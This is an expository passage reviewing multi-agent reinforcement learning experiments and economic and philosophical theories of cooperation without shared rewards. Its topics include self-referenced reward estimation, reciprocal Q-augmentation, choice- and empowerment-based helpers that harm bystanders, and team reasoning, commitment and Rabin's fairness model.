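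An agent that has never left the room can't make this calculation, because it has never experienced the reward for leaving and its model predicts no reward for any agent. The look-ahead often solves this problem because the agent's expectations about the future already differ slightly between positions, which is enough to make it try something other than staying put.

### How well self-referenced agents cooperate

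The researchers used a few trial runs to choose the settings for each kind of agent, then retrained the agents from scratch on eight new random seeds. The averages below come from those eight runs.

Agents can solve Escape Room without seeing others' rewards, but a version of them that works in one group may fail in another. With five agents, the best possible total is 17. Benevolent agents that could see the true rewards reached it every time, and so did self-referenced agents with inequity aversion and the look-ahead. Self-referenced agents with benevolence in the policy update averaged 15.7, while several other self-referenced versions earned nothing. In groups of every size tested, from two to twelve, at least one of sixteen self-referenced versions reached the optimum, but with five or more agents only two or three came within 10% of it.

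In **Clean Up**, also with five agents, seeing the true rewards led to the largest harvest and the worst division of it.

| Preference | Rewards used | Total apples | Poorest agent's apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (selfish) | Own only | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolence | Everyone's true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Self-referenced | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion | Everyone's true rewards | 964 | 96 |
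| Inequity aversion with look-ahead | Self-referenced | 1,353 | 252 |

The benevolent agents that saw the true rewards split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing. This kind of benevolence adds up the others' rewards regardless of who gets them, so it doesn't discourage such a split. The self-referenced agents with inequity aversion gathered about 12% fewer apples but divided them almost equally. They also shared the work fairly evenly, with the two lowest earners doing about half the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split.

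Inequity-averse agents did better with estimates of others' rewards than with the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make a cleaner look worse off than it is. An agent that has just eaten an apple seems far ahead of one that has been cleaning, although the cleaner will soon have apples too. If the penalty for being ahead is strong, the agents stop eating. The look-ahead corrects this by counting what the cleaner can expect to earn. It roughly doubled the harvest of the self-referenced agents, and the agents with true rewards in the table didn't have it. The advantage therefore seems to come from looking ahead rather than from not knowing others' rewards.

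The 12% gap also depends on group size. With three agents, the same kind of self-referenced learner gathered 664 apples, compared with 1,010 for benevolent agents that saw the true rewards. With seven agents, the figures were 1,006 and 2,609. At both sizes, the most productive agents left at least one member with nothing, so the self-referenced agents were still fairer, but the gap in apples gathered was much wider than 12%.

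In Commons Harvest, the self-referenced agents gathered clearly fewer apples than agents with access to others' true rewards. Seven selfish agents gathered 211 apples. Self-referenced agents with benevolence in the policy update gathered 416, and on average they ate their apples about four times later in the episode, a sign that they let the patches regrow. Agents with true rewards gathered 657 with benevolence and 744 with social value orientation. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to poor reward estimates, because the beam's penalty of 50 dominates what the reward model learns in this game.

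Some of the improvement over selfish agents may not come from concern for others. The researchers also trained agents on a rescaled version of their own reward, with no information about anyone else. These agents gathered 302 apples, and the poorest of them got 31, more than the poorest agent in any other group. At the other extreme, one agent in the benevolent groups with true rewards took about 560 of the 657 apples.

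### What better information does not solve

In every group that solved Escape Room, the same three agents stayed at the lever and each lost 1 per episode, while the other two each gained 10. To spread these losses, Mohamed and colleagues had each agent keep a long-run record of its estimates of every agent's rewards. An agent that has been ahead of the others gives less weight to its own gains, which makes it more likely to take a turn at the lever.

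With the ledger, one group of five inequity-averse agents shared the role in all eight runs. Its worst-off member gained about 1.3 per episode instead of losing 1, but the group's total fell from 17 to about 13. The agents were willing to take turns but had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever on the first step about 35% of the time. If five agents do this independently, exactly three pull about 18% of the time (10 × 0.35³ × 0.65²), which matches the observed frequency.

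The researchers then replaced another group's private ledgers with a single ledger of everyone's true rewards. The group's total reward hardly changed. These agents needed a way to coordinate, and knowing each other's exact rewards didn't give them one.

Restricting what agents see does more damage. When each agent in Clean Up saw only a small window around itself, the self-referenced agents with inequity aversion and the look-ahead earned nothing unless they had a memory. Their estimates of others' rewards were as accurate as before, but the look-ahead was now inaccurate for positions that the agents had never seen from that angle. Adding the look-ahead to agents that knew the true rewards ruined their cooperation too. Agents with benevolence in the policy update did much better, earning about 1,280 apples.

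### When tastes differ

In all these games, every agent gets the same reward for the same event, so a good model of one's own reward is also a good model of everyone else's. Mohamed and colleagues relaxed this condition in Clean Up by making an apple worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the others. A self-referenced agent can't detect the difference, because it values every apple at the reward it would get for eating that apple itself.

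The self-referenced agents still left their poorest member better off than the agents with true rewards did. Their poorest member earned 101 under benevolence, compared with 1 for the agents with true rewards, and 224 under inequity aversion, compared with 117. Neither kind of agent took account of who valued apples more. Even the agents that could see others' true rewards let everyone eat about the same number of apples, so those with the stronger taste for apples earned about twice the reward.

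This experiment is weak evidence that differences in taste are harmless. It had no comparison group that saw the true values and acted on them, so it could not test whether agents are misled by their own tastes. The difference in tastes was also mild, since all five agents liked apples.

Suppose instead that A can give B a bag of peanuts, which would reduce A's own reward by 1. A likes peanuts and thinks the gift is worth 5 to B. If A weights B's reward by α = 0.5, it gives B the peanuts, because 0.5 × 5 is more than 1. But B is allergic, and the gift is actually worth −20 to B. A selfish agent would have kept the peanuts and done no harm. Raising α only strengthens A's reason to give them, because it doesn't correct A's estimate of B's reward. Hewson's proposal for kind language models has the same fault.

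An agent could avoid the mistake by noticing that B never touches peanuts. Mohamed and colleagues suggest, as future work, that agents start by assuming others share their tastes and correct that assumption by watching what others choose. Agents would still not need access to anyone else's reward, but the others' behaviour would have to reveal what they want.

### Swapping roles

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, apply a similar idea to games with two players. Their agent learns a Q-function, which estimates the total reward that will follow from a pair of moves, its own and its partner's. It also learns to predict how its partner will respond to each move. It then scores a move by adding what it expects for itself to what it would expect with the roles swapped:

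Score = Q(my move, your move) + α × Q(your predicted move, my move)

The second term is the agent's estimate of what it would earn if it and its partner swapped moves. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent might expect its partner to cooperate. Cooperating then scores 3 + 3α, because both players get 3. Defecting scores 5 + 0α, because after a swap the agent would be the only cooperator and get 0. The agent therefore cooperates if α is above 2/3. An agent that can see its partner's reward has the same threshold, because both players face the same payoffs in this game.

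In tests on a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma, pairs of these agents, which guess at each other's rewards, quickly learned to earn the highest possible total reward. (In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, both get the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less, so each wants to go slightly lower than the other.) QMIX, a standard method that trains both players on their total reward, did not reach the highest total in any of the three games.

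The two players' payoffs don't have to match exactly. In one test, one player got 4 for exploiting the other, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, while the other player got 9, 7, −2 and −4 for the same outcomes. The agents still learned to cooperate. Morri and colleagues explain that both players need only rank the outcomes in the same order. An agent can misjudge the size of another's reward and still recognise what is good or bad for the other agent, except in cases like the peanuts.

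An agent that always uses this score is easy to exploit, so the method also includes retaliation. The agent learns a second policy with the sign of α reversed, which favors moves that are good for the agent and bad for its partner. It keeps a running total of how far its partner's moves fall short of what it would expect from a cooperator, and retaliates when the total passes a threshold. For example, if each defection adds 3 to the total and the threshold is 5, the agent forgives one defection and retaliates after the second. It then defects for a fixed number of rounds, clears the total and goes back to cooperating. This resembles tit-for-tat but is more patient.

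The table shows the results of pairing one of these agents with an ordinary selfish learner. The third column gives the reward of the agent without retaliation, then the selfish learner's reward. In the fourth column, the agent was still learning both of its policies as it played.

| Game | Two selfish learners, total | Without retaliation, each | With retaliation, total | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
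| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 0.7 and 3.7 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 2.9 and 3.8 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 4.9 and 8.5 | 16.8 | 20 |

Retaliation taught the selfish learner to cooperate almost perfectly in the first two games. It was less useful in a small two-player version of Clean Up, where the total was 14 for two selfish learners, 18 when an agent without retaliation replaced one of them, and 16 when the replacement had retaliation. These differences are small compared with the variation between the five runs. Morri and colleagues think that the players' main problem in this game was dividing the work, and that punishment does little to solve it. So far the method works only with two players, because in a larger group the agent would have to identify who had failed to cooperate and punish only that player.

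### Similar tastes and shared rewards

Someone who holds that cooperation requires shared reward could say that these agents share it in a sense. They have no shared reward signal, since each trains on its own reward and its own guesses about others' rewards. But each uses the same model to judge what is good for itself and for others, so it may have formed a concept of shared reward from its own experience of reward.

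The agents do represent the general idea that an apple is good for whoever eats it, but this is a concept of similar reward, not shared reward. If two people both love apples and one of them eats an apple, the other gets nothing. Two business partners who think of the profit as "ours", by contrast, have one total in mind. A self-referenced agent keeps a separate total for each agent, and an inequity-averse one needs separate totals so that it can compare them.

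Retaliation shows that understanding another's reward isn't enough to produce cooperation. Morri and colleagues' agent uses the same role-swapped estimate to help its partner and to hurt it, and only the sign in front of α changes. These agents are helpful because their designers chose to give the estimate a positive weight.

The experiments therefore refute the claim that agents must have access to others' rewards to cooperate. They do little to test the view that cooperation depends on *valuing* others' reward, because the agents that estimate others' rewards all have a social preference. The selfish learners that faced retaliation had no such preference and cooperated because their partner made it more rewarding, which supports the view that self-interest is enough. Agents can do without each other's rewards here because they have much the same tastes, which is a weaker kind of sharing.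 An agent whose partner wanted quite different things would need another way to help.

### Giving others more options

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, propose that an agent can help another by giving it more choices, without knowing or guessing what it wants. Someone who holds a door open for a stranger doesn't need to know where the stranger is going. To support the proposal, they cite a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that, under certain conditions, the best policy for most reward functions keeps options open. Because the theorem covers most goals rather than all of them, it doesn't guarantee that any particular agent will benefit.

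They call the agent that receives help the leader, and measure its choice in three ways:

- **Discrete choice** is the number of different states that the leader can reach in a given number of steps.
- **Entropic choice** also takes account of how likely each state is. It is the entropy of the leader's future state, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each state. If the leader is equally likely to end up in any of four places, its entropic choice is 2 bits. If it ends up in one of them 97% of the time and in each of the others 1% of the time, the figure is only about 0.24 bits.
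- **Immediate choice** is the entropy of the leader's next move. It is much easier to calculate, and the researchers used it in their larger experiments.

The last two measures depend on what the leader tends to do, which makes them odd measures of freedom. A diner who always orders the same dish has almost no immediate choice by this definition, however long the menu. A leader that finds all its moves equally bad has as much immediate choice as one that finds them all equally good. A helper could in principle raise its score by removing the one thing the leader wanted, so that the leader no longer cared where it went.

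In the experiments, the measure mostly correlated with the leader's success. The first experiment used a small grid with a closed door. The leader wanted an apple behind the door, which only the helper could open, by standing on a switch. The helper got no reward for the apple, but it learned to stand on the switch and let the leader through if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the leader's later choices.

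In a foraging game, two agents could collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. A helper that maximised the leader's immediate choice earned the leader about as much as a helper trained on the leader's own reward. With a cooperative partner, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of the maximum and its reward 94%, compared with 19% and 4% with a partner that moved at random.

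The foraging result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers calculated immediate choice from the leader's own Q-values, which are its estimates of the reward that will follow each move, to avoid errors from a learned model of the leader. The helper never received the leader's rewards, but its training signal came from the leader's estimates of them, so it had more information than a helper that only watched the leader move.

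In a game of tag, three helpers tried to protect a leader from three pursuers. The difference between cooperative and random partners was in the same direction as before.

| Leader's situation in tag | Immediate choice | Leader's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Partners move at random | 26.9% | −7.55 |
| Partners cooperate | 56.7% | −2.11 |

Helpers trained on the leader's choice learned to get in the pursuers' way, and the pursuers caught the leader less often than when it had no helpers or helpers that acted at random. These helpers also did better than helpers that received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it, whereas its choice changes at every step, so the helpers get feedback much sooner. This is another case where a shared reward aligned the agents' interests but gave them little information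 about what to do.

Another experiment tested differences in taste more directly than the apples in Clean Up did. At each step, a helper received one unit of each of three resources and divided them between two consumers. Each consumer used only two of the three resources, and their preferences differed. When the helper handed out resources at random, about 34% of the consumers' attempts to consume failed. When it maximised their choice, about 7% to 8% failed, about the same as when it trained on their actual rewards. A self-referenced helper that disliked one of the resources might have thrown it away.

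Apart from a small penalty for leaving the playing area in tag, these helpers had no rewards of their own that competed with the leader's interests. The experiments show that a helper can help another agent whose goals it doesn't know, but they don't show that an agent with interests of its own would give anything up to help.

### When help blocks the way

A helper that tries to protect the leader's options can end up harming the leader. In another version of the grid, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor. The leader could get the apple alone if the helper stayed out of the way. A helper that valued the leader's choices over time but planned only a short distance ahead went to the corridor's entrance and stayed there, so the leader never got the apple.

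The helper was doing what its objective required. On open floor, the leader can move in four directions or stay still. The corridor walls leave it fewer moves, so a helper with a short look-ahead treats entering the corridor as a loss of freedom for the leader. A helper that looks twelve steps ahead accounts for the leader being able to walk back out, and for the squares the leader would lose if the corridor were closed. Helpers that looked far ahead and gave enough weight to later choices did not block the corridor.

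Looking further ahead wouldn't help in every case, though. Suppose the leader wants to enter a room whose door will lock behind it. A far-sighted helper sees that the leader will permanently lose almost all its options, and so has even more reason to block the way. Many important human choices are like this. Someone who trains for years as a surgeon, or has a child, gives up many other possible lives, and a friend who cared only about keeping their options open would try to stop them.

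Self-reference and choice therefore fail in opposite cases. A host who cooks what she likes can make a wonderful meal for a guest who shares her tastes, but a terrible one for a guest who doesn't. A host who only offers more dishes is safer with strangers, but she can't tell when her guest would rather have one particular dish than the whole buffet.

### What happens to bystanders

A related measure, empowerment, is how much an agent's own actions determine its future. A passenger on a bus that picks its route at random may be equally likely to end up at any of four stops, but nothing she does affects which one. Her empowerment is the entropy, or uncertainty, of her future state minus the entropy that remains once we know her actions. This is 2 − 2 = 0 bits on the random bus, and 2 − 0 = 2 bits if she can choose her stop.

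Maximising another agent's empowerment can go wrong in the same way as maximising its choice. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested an earlier method based on empowerment in their two grids. An agent using this method opened the door only when it looked two to five steps ahead, and kept out of the corridor only when it looked one or two steps ahead.

The problem becomes harder when a third agent is present. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) placed an assistant, a user and a bystander in small grids with walls and movable boxes. (This Yang is not the one who designed Escape Room.) The user and the bystander each walked towards their own goals. The researchers trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help reach it. Neither objective gave the assistant a reason to care about the bystander. The researchers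 counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than when the assistant acted at random.

The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, out of 100 for each kind of assistant.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
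| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These rates measure how often the bystander lost empowerment, not how much it lost. The researchers count any loss, so an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander might still lower its empowerment in about half the layouts. The 96% figure is therefore much stronger evidence of a systematic effect than the figures near 50%. The random assistant is also a debatable standard of comparison, because it may free a trapped bystander by accident in some layouts.

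The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that couldn't pull boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander shut in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and letting the bystander out didn't help the user. When assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, those that inferred the user's goal froze it repeatedly whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistants that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because their calculations were already based on it moving at random.

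This is the same problem as when A and B share their rewards and A harms C for B's sake. It remains when the assistant protects options instead of rewards, because an assistant that gives the bystander's options no weight will close them off whenever that helps the user.

One remedy is to give bystanders some weight in the assistant's objective. In a test with 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original objective, which counted only the user's empowerment, had disempowered the bystander in 106 layouts. In those 106, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the other 48%. The bystander also earned significantly more reward, but the user earned significantly less than under the original objective.

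Someone who buys an assistant may not accept that loss, and the measure of empowerment doesn't determine how large a loss would be fair. Yang and colleagues gave the user and the bystander equal weight, but they acknowledge that no set of weights is correct. An assistant can help without knowing anyone's reward, but its designer still has to decide whose options count and how much. The assistant would also need to know what each bystander can do, which becomes less realistic as more people share the space.

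## The view that cooperation comes from group reasoning or commitment

The agents in the last three sections have different objectives, but most of them choose the individual action that best serves their objective, given what they expect others to do. Some economists and philosophers think cooperation often depends on a different way of choosing. People may ask what they should do together, or they may do their part because they are committed to it, even when another choice would leave them better off.

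### A game with identical rewards

In the game of Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low without communicating.

| | B chooses High | B chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who looks for the best reply to the other can't conclude that both should choose High, even though this seems obvious when they always get the same reward and so have no conflict. If A thinks that B will choose High with probability p, High is worth 2p to A and Low is worth 1 − p, so A should choose High if p is above 1/3. To find p, A has to work out what B will do. B faces the same problem, so neither can work out what to do without already knowing what the other will do. If each expected the other to choose Low, Low would be the best reply for both.

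Caring about each other doesn't help the players coordinate. If A gives B's reward a weight of α, every outcome becomes 1 + α times as valuable to A, so the threshold is still 1/3. Inequity aversion makes no difference either, since the rewards are always equal. Shared reward is therefore not enough for coordination, even between perfectly rational players.

In practice, people have no trouble coordinating in Hi-Lo. Gold and Sugden's *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2006) reports an experiment with two versions of the game. High paid ten times as much as Low in one version and only a ninth more in the other. In each version, 54 of 56 students chose High.

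A simple explanation for choosing High is that players make a rough guess about their partner. If you think your partner will choose at random, High is worth 1 on average and Low is worth 0.5. Independent learners that began with random moves would learn to choose High for the same reason. Gold and Sugden object that this explains success in an easy game by a flaw in the players' reasoning. But a rough guess is hardly a serious flaw, and the puzzle is a bigger problem for a theory of ideal rationality than for an account of how people actually coordinate.

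### Asking "What should we do?"

Gold and Sugden's own solution is team reasoning, in which each player works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does her part. They set it out roughly as follows:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. Every member identifies with the group, which means thinking of it as a single agent with a single aim.
3. Every member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
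4. One combination of actions gives the group a higher payoff than any other.
5. So I should do my part in that combination.

Steps 2 to 4 have to be common knowledge, which means all members know them, know that the others know them, and so on. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both players to choose High, so each chooses High without first having to predict the other's choice.

One objection is that groups don't have minds, so it's mysterious to say that "we" want something. Gold and Sugden reply that each person goes through these steps in her own head. They don't claim that the group is an agent in any deeper sense, and they think two strangers pushing a car can reason this way.

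Team reasoning also helps explain what makes an action cooperative. Suppose two people often compete for food, and everyone knows that the first will demand all of it and the second will back down. Each does what is best given what the other does, and their intentions fit together, but we wouldn't say they are cooperating. Gold and Sugden argue that philosophers who define joint action by the participants' intentions have trouble excluding such cases. They propose instead that people act jointly when they form their intentions by reasoning as a group.

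In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players' total is highest if both cooperate. If the group's payoff is this total, team reasoners cooperate, while individual reasoners still defect. Gold and Sugden consider both ways of reasoning valid, but their premises are incompatible, because a player can't reason as both a separate agent and part of a larger one in the same argument. Team reasoning therefore makes cooperation rational for people who identify with their group, but it doesn't show that anyone has to do so.

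The result also depends on how the group's payoff is defined. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, the total would be highest when one player exploited the other. The total would be the same whichever player defected, so the players couldn't use the steps above to decide who should.

### A group goal or mutual benefit

The economist Michael Bacharach developed the fullest mathematical theory of team reasoning. According to Sugden (2014), in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, Bacharach thought that identifying with a group is a psychological change, not a rational choice. We can judge whether an action is rational only once we know whose aims it is meant to serve. A person who identifies with a group takes the group's payoff as her aim, and Bacharach expected people to do this more often when they could all do better by reasoning as a group than by reasoning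 separately.

Sugden thinks this theory leaves out something important about cooperation, because a group's payoff can rise while one of its members loses. Suppose a joint plan would give A 8 and B −2, while doing nothing would give both 0. If the group's payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs, then on this theory B should accept the plan despite the loss.

Bacharach's players also do their part without assurance that others will do theirs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who identifies with the pair cooperates even if she is almost certain that her partner will defect, because her cooperation would still give the pair a total of 5 instead of 2. She acts just like a prosocial agent with an α of 1, and a selfish partner can exploit her just as easily.

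Sugden replaces the group's payoff with a mutually beneficial practice. In a two-player game, this is a combination of actions that gives each player more than she could guarantee herself whatever the other did. Mutual cooperation in our Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies because it gives each player 3, and each can guarantee only 1 by defecting. The plan in which B loses 2 does not qualify, because B could guarantee 0 by refusing.

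In larger groups, Sugden requires both that everyone end up better off and that every part of the group benefit from the rest doing their share. He shows why the second condition is needed with an example of three drivers stuck in a snowdrift. If at least one of them digs, all three can get out, which is worth 4 to each. Digging takes effort that counts as a loss of 6, split equally among those who dig. If all three dig, each gains 4 − 2 = 2. If only two dig, they gain 1 each and the third gains 4. All three then do better than the 0 they could guarantee by waiting, but the arrangement fails the second condition because the two who dig get nothing from the third.

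A player who reasons in Sugden's way does her part only if she has reason to believe that the others will do theirs and that they reason as she does. Sugden compares this to signing a contract that takes effect once everyone has signed.

Bacharach's version requires a common good, a single payoff that all the members want to increase, so his players must have a concept of shared reward. Sugden's players keep their separate interests, and each only has to recognise that the practice benefits the others as well as herself. This mutual gain is an overlap of interests, which is weaker than a shared reward.

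But because Sugden's theory gives up the common good, it no longer gives a purely rational solution to Hi-Lo, the game that made team reasoning attractive. Both players gain by choosing Low together as well as by choosing High together, so both combinations are mutually beneficial practices. Sugden's players choose High only if they have reason to expect the other player to do so, for instance because people usually do. He accepts this because people often cooperate by following conventions that are less than ideal, such as the informal rules about who gives way on the road.

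### Sympathy and commitment

Sugden's players expect to benefit from cooperating, even if they could sometimes gain more by letting others down. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen broke more radically with self-interest. He criticized the assumption, stated by the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881, that every agent is "actuated only by self-interest". Edgeworth thought this a reasonable assumption about war and trade, though he didn't believe it of people in general.

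Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that Sen's argument depends on separating the motives of narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. You act from sympathy when another person's welfare affects your own. You act from commitment when you do something for a reason other than your own welfare, even if it leaves you worse off.

Suppose Dan and Eve have each promised to drive an elderly neighbour to the doctor, and both would rather stay at home. Dan would be upset all day if his neighbour missed her appointment, so he is better off driving her. He acts from sympathy. Eve would not be upset. A day at home is worth 6 to her and the drive is worth 4, including any satisfaction she would get from helping. She acts from commitment, because she drives her neighbour only to keep her promise.

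Sen regards action based on sympathy as egoistic in a sense, since Dan's own welfare is at stake. Peacock, who examines Sen's concept of sympathy, concludes that it differs from commitment in the person's reason for choosing, not in how much welfare she expects. Even if Eve turned out to enjoy the drive, she would have acted from commitment as long as her reason was the promise. Her motive is easier to see when keeping the promise leaves her worse off.

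Commitment is a counterexample to the claim that cooperation requires shared reward. Suppose Eve and someone like her promise each other to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both do. Each gets 3, although either could have got 5 by breaking the promise. Neither receives any of the other's reward or needs to care how much the other gets. They have to understand what a promise is, but don't need to think of their rewards as a common good.

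Some commitments are more closely tied to shared goods. Sen points out that the claims of families, communities and social classes lie between a person's own claims and the claims of everyone. A worker who joins a strike at her own expense may well be thinking of a good she shares with the other strikers.

People like Eve are also harder to identify than to imagine. Gold and Sugden cite evidence that 40% to 50% of people typically cooperate when they play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, anonymously and for money. Some of them may be committed to cooperating, but others may care about their partner or be reasoning as a team, and their choice alone doesn't reveal which. Commitment doesn't have to be kind either, because Eve could keep her word without caring whether doing so helped her neighbour.

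### Kindness and what a person could have given

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, starts from a different observation about motives. People like to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, and they judge kindness partly by what the other person could have done instead. He measures A's kindness to B as

(what B gets − fair share) / (most B could get − least B could get)

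The fair share is halfway between the most and the least that B could get. This calculation leaves out wasteful options, where one person could do better without the other doing worse. In each row below, A gives B 5 and keeps 5.

| A's options (A's payoff, B's payoff) | B's fair share | Kindness of choosing 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 or 9, 1 | 3 | (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 |
| 5, 5 or 1, 9 | 7 | (5 − 7)/(9 − 5) = −0.5 |
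| Only 5, 5 | 5 | 0, since A has no choice |

Under Rabin's measure, an equal split is kind if A could have kept almost everything, and unkind if A could have given B almost everything. Calling it unkind is debatable, since many people wouldn't blame A for refusing to keep only 1 so that B could have 9. Rabin calls the measure purposely simplistic and shows that his main results hold for other ways of setting the fair share.

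Each player in his model then tries to maximise

U = own reward + other's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

A player raises this total by being kind if the other player is kind and unkind if the other is unkind.

Suppose two such players expect each other to cooperate in our Prisoner's Dilemma. Each could take 5 and leave the other with 0, so cooperating has a kindness of 0.5 and defecting has a kindness of −0.5. Cooperating is worth 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 and defecting is worth 5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 5.25, so both would defect. But if we divide the rewards by ten, cooperating is worth 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 and defecting is worth 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Mutual cooperation is then a fairness equilibrium, in which each player maximises U and is right about what the other will do and what the other expects. This holds as long as the rewards are less than a quarter of their original size.

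Mutual defection is a fairness equilibrium regardless of the size of the rewards, because players who expect each other to defect see each other as unkind. A fixed weight α on the other's reward can't produce both mutual cooperation and mutual defection in this game, since an agent with α above 2/3 also cooperates with defectors.

If the rules force B to cooperate, B's cooperation is no longer kind, so A has no reason to return it and defects. An agent with an α above 2/3 would still cooperate, because its choice affects B's reward in the same way as before.

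Rabin's players have a social preference, but whether they want to help or hurt others depends on what they think those others intend. Kindness in his sense also doesn't require acting for another's good without counting on a return. He defines it by a person's choice and her beliefs about what the other player will do, so someone who gives generously only to impress onlookers still counts as kind.

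### When trust benefits both sides

Sugden uses a Trust Game to argue that even this account of kindness leaves out an ordinary form of cooperation. Player A can hold, which leaves both players with 0, or send. If A sends, B can keep everything, so that A gets −1 and B gets 5, or return some of it, so that each gets 2. People in B's position sometimes return some of the money, even though they would get more by keeping it all.

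B may return the money because of a preference about the final rewards, such as altruism or a dislike of being far ahead. But this explanation would apply equally if A had never made a choice, so it leaves out the possibility that B is repaying A's trust.

Rabin's kindness does take account of A's choice, but it doesn't explain the repayment either. If A is sure that B will return the money, A is choosing between 0 for both and 2 for both. Sending then costs A nothing, so it isn't kind. B has no kindness to repay and would keep the money. If B returns it with probability q, A's expected payoff from sending is 3q − 1. Sending is a sacrifice, and so counts as kind, only if q is below 1/3, which means B will probably keep the money.

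B might instead feel guilty about disappointing A. Sugden replies with another game. If B does what A hopes, A gets 2 and B loses 2. If B refuses, A loses 5 and B gets 0. A may be counting on B here too, but B could reasonably feel like the target of a confidence trick and owe A nothing.

On Sugden's account, sending and returning are two parts of a practice that benefits both players. A does the first part, trusting B to do the second, and B honors that trust by doing it. Neither has to make a sacrifice out of kindness or adopt a group goal.

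Ordinary shopping often has the same structure, except that a customer who ran off with the bread would probably end up worse off, so self-interest is enough to make her pay. Sugden argues that she and the baker can still intend the exchange to benefit them both. This is plausible, but as long as honesty is also in their own interest, nobody watching the shop could tell which motive they had.

### Can every motive be written as a reward?

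A critic might say that Eve must have wanted to keep her promise more than she wanted to stay at home, or she would have stayed. If we give keeping the promise a value of 7, she maximises her reward like everyone else. We could assign a value like this to explain any choice, so cooperation without reward seems impossible.

Sen discusses the version of this argument that economists call revealed preference. If you choose one thing over another, they say that you prefer the thing you chose, and they assign it a higher utility. Anyone whose choices are consistent then appears to maximise her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a militant who acts for her class. Sen objects that this defines people's preferences by their behaviour and then uses those preferences to explain the same behaviour.

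He acknowledges that the theory isn't completely empty, because people can choose inconsistently. But if someone picks tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, it is hard to tell whether they are being inconsistent, like variety, or have changed their mind.

Sugden makes a similar point about social preferences. We can always suppose that a player prefers to do exactly what she did in a particular game, but this doesn't explain why she did it or predict what she will do in the next game. A more specific claim, such as that Eve gives her partner's reward a weight of 0.7, can explain why she cooperates in our Prisoner's Dilemma. It also predicts that she won't give up 1 for her partner to gain 1.2, because 0.7 × 1.2 is only 0.84, so the claim is wrong if she does.

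The same standard applies to commitment and team reasoning. "She was committed to it" is no better than "she preferred it" if our only evidence is that she did it. The explanation becomes useful when we can use it to predict other behavior, such as that Eve will keep a promise even when her partner has little to gain from it.

The critic also changes what "reward" means. In the example, Eve's day was worth 4 to her and could have been worth 6. The figure of 7 only records what she chose. Even if we call it a reward, it isn't shared, because it doesn't go up when her neighbour does better and her neighbour receives none of it. The argument could show at most that everyone who cooperates is pursuing something, which is far weaker than the claim that they are pursuing something in common.

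A reward can explain what a learning program does, because the programmer chooses the reward in advance. But a programmer could reward a program just for keeping agreements, regardless of what its partners earned. The program would then cooperate to earn a reward that it didn't share with them.

Rabin shows that some motives can't be written as a fixed reward for each outcome. In his example, two people want to spend an evening together, but he prefers the opera and she prefers boxing. He thinks she is going to the boxing. If he also thinks she expects him there, he wants to go too. If he thinks she expects him at the opera, he concludes that she is spoiling her own evening to spoil his, and when the stakes are small enough, he would rather go to the opera and spoil hers in return.

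She goes to the boxing in both cases, so his two choices lead to the same two outcomes, but he ranks those outcomes in opposite orders. His reward would have to depend on what he thinks she believes. Rabin mentions a proposal to make this fit ordinary game theory by treating beliefs as part of each player's strategy. A critic can keep expanding the description until any motive fits, but a reward that depends on all of this no longer measures only how much each person gets.

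### Experiments on team reasoning

Hi-Lo seems a good test because social preferences don't help players choose between High and Low. Colman and Gold (2017) find team reasoning a convincing explanation of both coordination in such games and cooperation in social dilemmas. Duijf argues in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* that it can succeed where theories that only adjust players' payoffs fail. But the students who chose High may just have guessed that their partner was equally likely to choose either option, so their choices are weak evidence of team reasoning.

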